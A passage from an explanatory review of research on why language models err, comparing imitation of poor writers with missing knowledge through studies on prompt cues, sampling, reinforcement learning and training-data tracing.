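| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Detailed labels made the models perform much worse on five-token prompts. On prompts of 25 or 50 tokens, the models trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the unlabelled model, but scores varied enough between runs that these differences are uncertain.

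Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula in which the choices that the labels reveal replace the author. A model that often receives labels learns to continue each kind of text well but gets less training in inferring which kind it is reading. A longer prompt makes the choices easy to infer, so this weakness no longer matters. Probes supported the explanation. In models that had often received labels, classifiers could barely recover the labels from the models' activity after five tokens but could after 50.

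The average loss on the token after a five-token prompt was almost identical with and without labels (0.8866 and 0.8867), even though accuracy on such prompts fell from 81% to zero. The paper doesn't explain how both can be true.

The model that had seen all five labels had clearly learned the grammars, because five more tokens in the prompt, which help to identify a grammar but don't teach it, raised its score from 0% to 74%. A tester who used only the short prompt would have concluded that it had learned nothing. The gains in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* show a milder version of this pattern, since they appeared mostly when solved examples made the prompt longer.

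### Expert personas and flawed prompts

Users of assistant models often begin a prompt with an explicit author cue, such as "you are a physics expert". In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested such personas on six models with difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. An expert persona in the question's field made no significant difference to the scores, except with one model. Personas with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, generally lowered the scores.

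Assistant models can therefore answer below their ability when a prompt asks them to, much as the chess model played worse once Karvonen subtracted the skill vector. Telling them "you are an expert" doesn't seem to draw out any extra expertise, probably because assistant training already makes them write like a competent author by default. If so, the errors that remain on such questions are more likely to come from missing knowledge, or from habits that a one-line persona doesn't affect. A simpler explanation for the toddler persona's low scores is that the models were following an instruction to act like a toddler.

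A prompt can imply a bad writer without mentioning one. Gwern advised GPT-3 users to avoid typing errors, because the model might continue the text as if an idiot had written it. The clearest evidence comes from code, which researchers can test by running it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, wrote worse code when the example programs in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, and the gap was larger for larger models.

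The missing-knowledge account can't easily explain this result, because the model and the problem stayed the same and only the quality of the examples changed. We would also expect the trend with size if the model were imitating, since a larger model is better at noticing subtle bugs and therefore at matching them. However, Codex could have treated the bugs as part of the task without estimating anyone's skill, just as a model may learn a wrong rule from wrong examples.

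This was a model from 2021 with little training beyond next-token prediction. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, mistakes in earlier turns did not harm recent models that reason before they answer. Flawed prompts may therefore matter less for current assistants, at least on tasks where the model can check its work.

### Right answers by luck

Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to keep the prompt fixed and ask many times. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

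1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

The same formula applies to a model that knows nothing. If it picks at random among five options, it has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 20 attempts. With 256 random guesses at a birthday, the chance is about 50%. In a mathematics contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance is 64% with 1,024 guesses. So Gwern's rule that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge holds only if the right answer comes up more often than it would by guessing.

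Random guessing would produce someone's true birthday about once in 365 attempts, so a model that gives it eight times in 100 is probably not just lucky. It may have learned the date, or it may give that date often for everybody, since models don't guess evenly. A tester can check by asking for the birthdays of invented people and counting how often the same date comes up.

It also helps to choose tasks that are hard to pass by accident, such as writing a program that must pass a thorough set of tests or a proof that a computer will verify. A correct number can be a lucky guess, even when it follows several lines of faulty working.

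### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The problem of luck is part of a larger dispute about the reinforcement learning stage of assistant training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The trained versions solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with many attempts, often hundreds. The researchers concluded that this training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

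An invented example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a base model can solve 90% of problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt, and its trained version can solve only 70%, each with a 90% chance. On one attempt, the base model solves 4.5% of the problems and the trained version solves 63%. After 100 attempts, the base model has solved about 89% and the trained version 70%.

Some of the base model's extra successes could be luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid line of reasoning for most of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that every attempt should be checked this way. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a language model judged the reasoning valid. On mathematics contests,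 the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts they allowed. Their result depends on how well the judging model recognises bad reasoning.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and found tasks that the trained model could solve but the base model failed in every attempt. We would expect this if training had added a new ability, although the base model might still have solved these tasks with more attempts or a better prompt.

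Part of the disagreement is about what "ability" means. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts passes Gwern's test, if luck is ruled out. But that solution is useless to someone who can't tell it from the other 999 attempts, and a training method that raises the success rate to one in two has changed the model in an important way. Neither result means that the base model's failures were imitations of poor writers, since it may have been choosing among methods it had only partly learned.

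### Sharpened sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) got better answers from base models without further training. Their method samples whole answers in proportion to p(x)<sup>α</sup>, where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the complete answer x and α is greater than 1. This *sharpens* the distribution by shifting probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. The program generates an answer, then repeatedly rewrites parts of it, accepting or rejecting each new version based on its probability under the model.

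Lowering the temperature favours the likelier tokens at each step, which can give a different result from favouring the likelier complete answers. Suppose that a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and always finishes it correctly in the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with method B and reaches one of six equally likely wrong answers. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each token, so the model picks A only 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers instead raises the correct answer's share from 40% to 73% (0.16 out of 0.22), because each wrong answer starts with a probability of only 10%.

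On tests of mathematics, programming and science, Karan and Du's method came close to the single-attempt scores of models trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes exceeded them. It uses no correct answers or outside judge, so it can only draw on what is already in the base model. This is good evidence that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning on such tests comes from eliciting abilities the base model already has. The method needs much more computing per answer because the model writes many versions of each one.

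Like low temperature, sharpening relies on mistakes being scattered. If six true wordings have a probability of 10% each and one popular error has 40%, sharpening picks the error 73% of the time. It should therefore work better on algebra than on a shared misconception, such as the idea that the two streams of air passing a wing meet behind it. For shared misconceptions, a more promising test is to cue the model to write as a better-informed author.

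### A two-by-two test

A cue can show that knowledge was present, and supplied facts can make up for knowledge that was absent. A tester who tries both, separately and together, learns more than from either alone. The test needs one set of questions and four prompts. Two have an ordinary cue, such as a forum post, and two have an expert cue, such as the opening of a textbook chapter. One prompt of each pair also contains the relevant facts. The scores below are invented:

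| | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cue | 50% | 85% |
| Expert cue | 60% | 90% |

Without the facts, the expert cue adds 10 points. The cue contains no answers, so the model must have had the knowledge for at least those questions and not used it. The facts add 35 points with the ordinary cue and 30 with the expert cue. The 30 points are a better estimate of what the model lacks, because the 35 include questions that the expert cue could also have fixed. Even 30 may be too high, since another cue might have brought out more knowledge.

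The *interaction* is the cue's effect with the facts minus its effect without them. The cue adds 5 points with the facts and 10 without, so the interaction is −5. A negative value suggests that the benefits of the cue and the facts partly overlap, as they would if the model had already learned some of the facts but didn't use them under the ordinary cue. A positive value would suggest that the model needs both, for example because it doesn't use the supplied facts when it imitates a careless author.

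If neither change ever spoils a correct answer, the four scores put limits on what was wrong with the other half of the answers:

| What corrects the answer | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| The cue but not the facts | 0 to 5% |
| Either one alone | 5 to 10% |
| The facts but not the cue | 25 to 30% |
| Only the two together | 0 to 5% |
| Neither | 10% |

The first two rows fit the imitation account, and the third fits missing knowledge. The last row may include questions on which the model loses track of the material even when the prompt contains everything it needs. To replace these ranges with exact shares, the tester has to compare each question's results under all four prompts, not just the totals.

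An interaction of −5 is weak evidence by itself. With the facts supplied, only 15 points are left to gain, so any cue will look weaker. The expert cue has about the same effect on the odds of a correct answer in both columns, multiplying them by 1.5 without the facts (from 1 to 1.5) and by about 1.6 with them (from 5.7 to 9). Distinguishing an interaction of 5 points from chance would also take more than about 1,100 questions per prompt if each score came from a separate set of questions. Using the same questions for all four scores usually reduces that number.

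If the expert cue had added nothing in either column, the missing-knowledge explanation would seem more plausible, but the model might also have failed to respond to the cue, as the ordinarily trained model mostly did with site names. A change in vocabulary or sentence length would at least show that the model had responded to the cue.

The facts themselves are a problem, because somebody has to write them down. A clear, well-organised paragraph about lift gives the model the physics and also suggests that a competent person is writing. Part of the 35-point gain could come from that second effect. Two further prompts, both with the ordinary cue, help to separate them:

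- **The same facts in clumsy wording.** This keeps the content and removes the sign of a good author.
- **Good prose on an unrelated subject.** This keeps the sign of a good author and removes the content.

Suppose, again with invented scores, that the clumsy facts give 80% instead of 85%. The content then probably accounts for at least 30 of the 35 points, since bad wording is more likely to lower the score than raise it. The other 5 could come from the implied author, or the clumsy version may be harder for the model to process. If a polished paragraph about medieval trade raises the score from 50% to 55%, the implied author is the more likely reason. If the score stays at 50%, it becomes more plausible that the clumsy version is harder to process, although good writing about medieval trade may not imply an author who knows about wings. All three passages should be about the same length,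 and a reader should check that the clumsy one still states every fact.

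## Searching the training data for the source of an error

Researchers cannot prove that a model lacks knowledge by prompting it alone. If the developer has published the training data, researchers can also check what the model had a chance to learn. They can count how often the correct fact appears, search for the error, and estimate which documents made the model more likely to produce the error.

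### How often the fact appears

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" by finding those that mention both Dante and Florence. Their name-recognition program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on a 128-core machine.

Models answered questions more accurately when their training data contained more relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of general-knowledge questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. These counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 relevant documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. A count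 of ten therefore means about three documents that give the answer.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents were responsible for the earlier accuracy. However, removing the documents cut the corpus by about 30% and shortened training by the same amount, which may explain part of the fall.

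Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more precise change. They took facts that the open OLMo 2 models first got right after a particular stretch of training, then repeated that stretch with some documents replaced by unrelated ones:

| Documents replaced | Share of the text in that stretch | Effect on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Those naming both things the fact connects | 0.5% to 4.7% | Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above always giving the commonest answer |
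| Those naming either one | 17% to 44% | The models no longer learned the facts |

Documents that mention both Paris and France help a model learn that Paris is the capital, but the model also learns from documents that mention only one of them, or from earlier training text. Counting only documents that mention both names therefore misses some of the relevant evidence.

Later studies also found that frequency matters but is not the only factor. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) checked over 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. In 16 of the models, model size and the frequency of the topic in training data together explained 60% of the variation in how well the models recalled references. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of people and things more accurately than a search for their names, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a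 model learns or forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

A count of zero can also mean that the search failed. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out names with a count of zero for this reason, and Kandpal and colleagues also discarded questions with a count of zero.

How often a name appears in the training text seems to matter less when the prompt contains the facts. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and asked OLMo 3 questions about both versions. The change in accuracy had no clear relation to how common the original names were in the model's training text.

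### Word-for-word matches with OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for a model's own words in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, that means searching 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data and cannot be extended without losing the match. A stretch may not continue past a full stop or a line break.
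2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which are usually long or contain rare words. A 458-token answer, the average length in the researchers' tests, would leave 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

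The search is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds on average. The index needs fast storage, and the production system has 40 terabytes of it.

Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's output may not have caused the output and may not be evidence that it is true. For example, a page debunking the claim that air split by a wing meets again behind it may contain the false sentence word for word. An AI judge rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

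Exact matching also misses paraphrases. If a model repeats a misconception in new words, OLMoTrace may find nothing even if thousands of pages contain that misconception. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token fragments with renamed variables, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it did much worse than a method that tolerates small changes.

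A match must also include the false claim to explain it, but it may lie in another part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how the probability of an output would change if developers removed one document from the training data and trained the model again. Doing this for every document would be impossibly expensive, so the method uses an approximation based on the finished model:

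I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the output. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number per parameter, which shows how much a small change in that parameter changes the loss for z. If the gradients of the document and the output point the same way, training on the document also made the output more probable, and the score is positive. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters that way would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training text.

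For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. They could then rank all 365 million passages in C4 by their influence on an 8-billion-parameter model, using an index of 87 terabytes.

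The passages ranked as most influential on the model's prediction often did not state the fact being predicted. At least one of the top ten passages stated it for 51.5% of the facts tested, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the influential passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, while the keyword results raised it by 0.83%. Passages that repeat a common answer, such as "English" for a question about language, can affect a prediction more than a passage that states the fact.

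In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on facts whose source they knew. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that support certain facts, then selected facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. Even with the best of three approximations, at most 35% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both things that a fact connects. For models trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26%. Some of the other sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which rank highly because the method gives more weight to each word of a short text.

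The theory also assumes that training reached a point where no small change to the model's weights could lower the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Influence functions can miss the effect of a group of documents. If 10,000 pages repeat the story about wings, removing one changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though together they caused the error.

Testing the estimates properly requires retraining models, which takes a lot of computing time even for small ones. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours in total, and the retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700.

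Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers by their largest model. For 28.5% of them, the method found passages that stated the model's answer, but many of these answers were correct and just differed from the answer key. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the key listed "comedian". Most of the influential passages shared only a name, or part of one, with the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

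This is good evidence that missing knowledge caused many of these errors. But the method overlooks many relevant passages, so the share of copied errors could be higher than it appears. The questions were also about individual people, places and organisations, and questions about popular misconceptions might give a different result.

### What the counts suggest

The frequency of the error and the frequency of the correct fact have to be read together:

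| In the training data | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Error common, correct fact rare | Both accounts: the model repeats its sources and had little chance to learn better |
| Error common, correct fact common | Imitation, if a cue for a better author corrects the answer |
| Error rare, correct fact rare | Missing knowledge |
| Error rare, correct fact common | A failure of storage, retrieval or sampling |

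In the last case, the model may never have stored the fact in a usable form, may fail to recall it for this question, or may have sampled an improbable token. Repeating and rewording the question helps to tell these apart.

For a common error, researchers can also compare how often the model makes it, at a temperature of 1, with how often writers do. Suppose 70% of pages about wings contain the claim that the two streams of air meet again. If 70% of a base model's answers also contain it, imitation is a good explanation. If only 5% of pages contain the claim but 70% of the answers do, imitation alone cannot explain the error.

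*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) classified errors in a similar way, by searching the training data for both the correct fact and the error. For some errors, the data contained both. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the C4 dataset often contained a Wikipedia article with the correct one.

But a model could easily fail to learn a fact from a single article, since BLOOM-176B missed most questions with about ten relevant documents. The senator questions also come from the study of snowballing errors by Zhang, Press and colleagues, so a model may have invented the college to support an answer it had already given. Finding the correct article in the training data therefore does not show whether the fact was too rare to learn or the model learned it and failed to use it.

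Some errors cannot be traced to a source in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements in summaries by the more reliable models and found that in 83% of cases the model had misread the text in its prompt. The prompt contained the necessary information, so a lack of training data on the subject cannot explain these errors, though they still count as missing knowledge in the broad sense.

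### Seventy-three packages that do not exist

Invented software packages make a good example, because a program can check whether a package exists and whether its name appears in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues gave models programming problems from the website Stack Overflow and checked every package the answers imported against the official index of Python packages. OLMo 7B, an assistant model, imported 73 different packages that were not in the index. Of these names, 28 (38%) occur in Dolma, the corpus its developers used to train the base model.

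The model cannot have copied those 45 names from Dolma, though some could come from the text used in its assistant training. It more likely guessed them by combining familiar parts of names. That is consistent with missing knowledge, but the search did not cover real packages suited to each task. If Dolma mentioned such packages often, the model may have learned about them but failed to recall them.

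The other 28 names could be copies, but not necessarily of bad writing. The researchers read the matching documents for five names from each model. Some names belonged to files in the programmer's own project, and others to packages that had since become obsolete or to programs in other languages. One of OLMo's names, "your_project_directory", looks like a placeholder that readers of a tutorial should replace. The original code was sensible, but the models reused lines from it where they don't work. These errors involve both imitation of competent writers and missing knowledge of what the names referred to.

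Some names may also occur in Dolma by coincidence. To control for this, one could search Dolma for 73 equally plausible names that the model did not produce. If 22 of those occurred there, the 28 matches would be weak evidence of copying. With only 73 names, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

These counts give little support to the idea that OLMo invented packages by imitating incompetent programmers. They fit the missing-knowledge explanation better, though they don't prove it.

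### Quality scores and Wikipedia style

Counting individual claims is slow, but the quality scores that developers already calculate for each page are not a good substitute, because the classifiers that assign them respond to style. High scores for a model's sources are not enough to conclude that it had little bad writing to imitate and plenty of good information to learn from.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, a public web corpus, and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. The instructions were to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that developers use to select educational pages, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 5:

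| Classifier | Originals | Rewritten pages | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

A typical filter keeps pages that score at least 3. At that threshold, the classifiers accepted about 5% to 7% of rewritten pages whose originals had scored 2 or less. In a further test of FineWeb-Edu with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

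Some individual scores changed much more, including those of two pages that became no more informative when rewritten. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewriting model turned it into an impersonal report about "a user". A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79.

Part of this effect comes from how the classifiers were trained. A larger language model scored sample pages, and each classifier learned to reproduce those scores. For FineWeb-Edu, the scoring criteria include coherent organisation, clear writing and educational content, but not accuracy. A clear, well-organised lesson on the false theory of lift could therefore earn a high score.

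The larger model may also have scored the pages too high. When students scored 100 of them using the same instructions, their average was 0.77 points lower. But the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz told the rewriting model to preserve the content but did not check that it had. In one of their examples, the model ended a lesson on binary code with a new sentence recommending the lesson to teachers. Additions like this could explain some of the higher scores, though probably not the tea review's. They also occurred when researchers rewrote pages for training.

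A model trained on a corpus filtered this way might write good prose but lack knowledge that was available on the web. The study did not train any models on the rewritten pages, so it does not show how large this effect would be.

### What outsiders cannot check in a closed corpus

Many developers keep their training data private, even some who release their models' parameters. Outsiders then have to use a public corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from OpenWebText. This is reasonable for questions about common and rare facts, because five public corpora ranked the questions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

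A substitute corpus is much less useful for tracing a particular error. Ravichander and colleagues searched OpenWebText for 25 package names that GPT-4 had invented and found 13. This shows that those names existed on the web, but not that GPT-4 learned them there. The other 12 may still have been in GPT-4's training data, so their absence from OpenWebText proves little either.

Outsiders also cannot tell which pages the developer filtered out, repeated or rewrote, or what text it used for assistant training. Influence functions require the model's parameters as well as its data, and Nadkarni and colleagues' method also requires copies of the model saved partway through training. A developer could answer some of these questions without releasing the corpus by letting researchers submit a claim and reporting how many documents support or contradict it.
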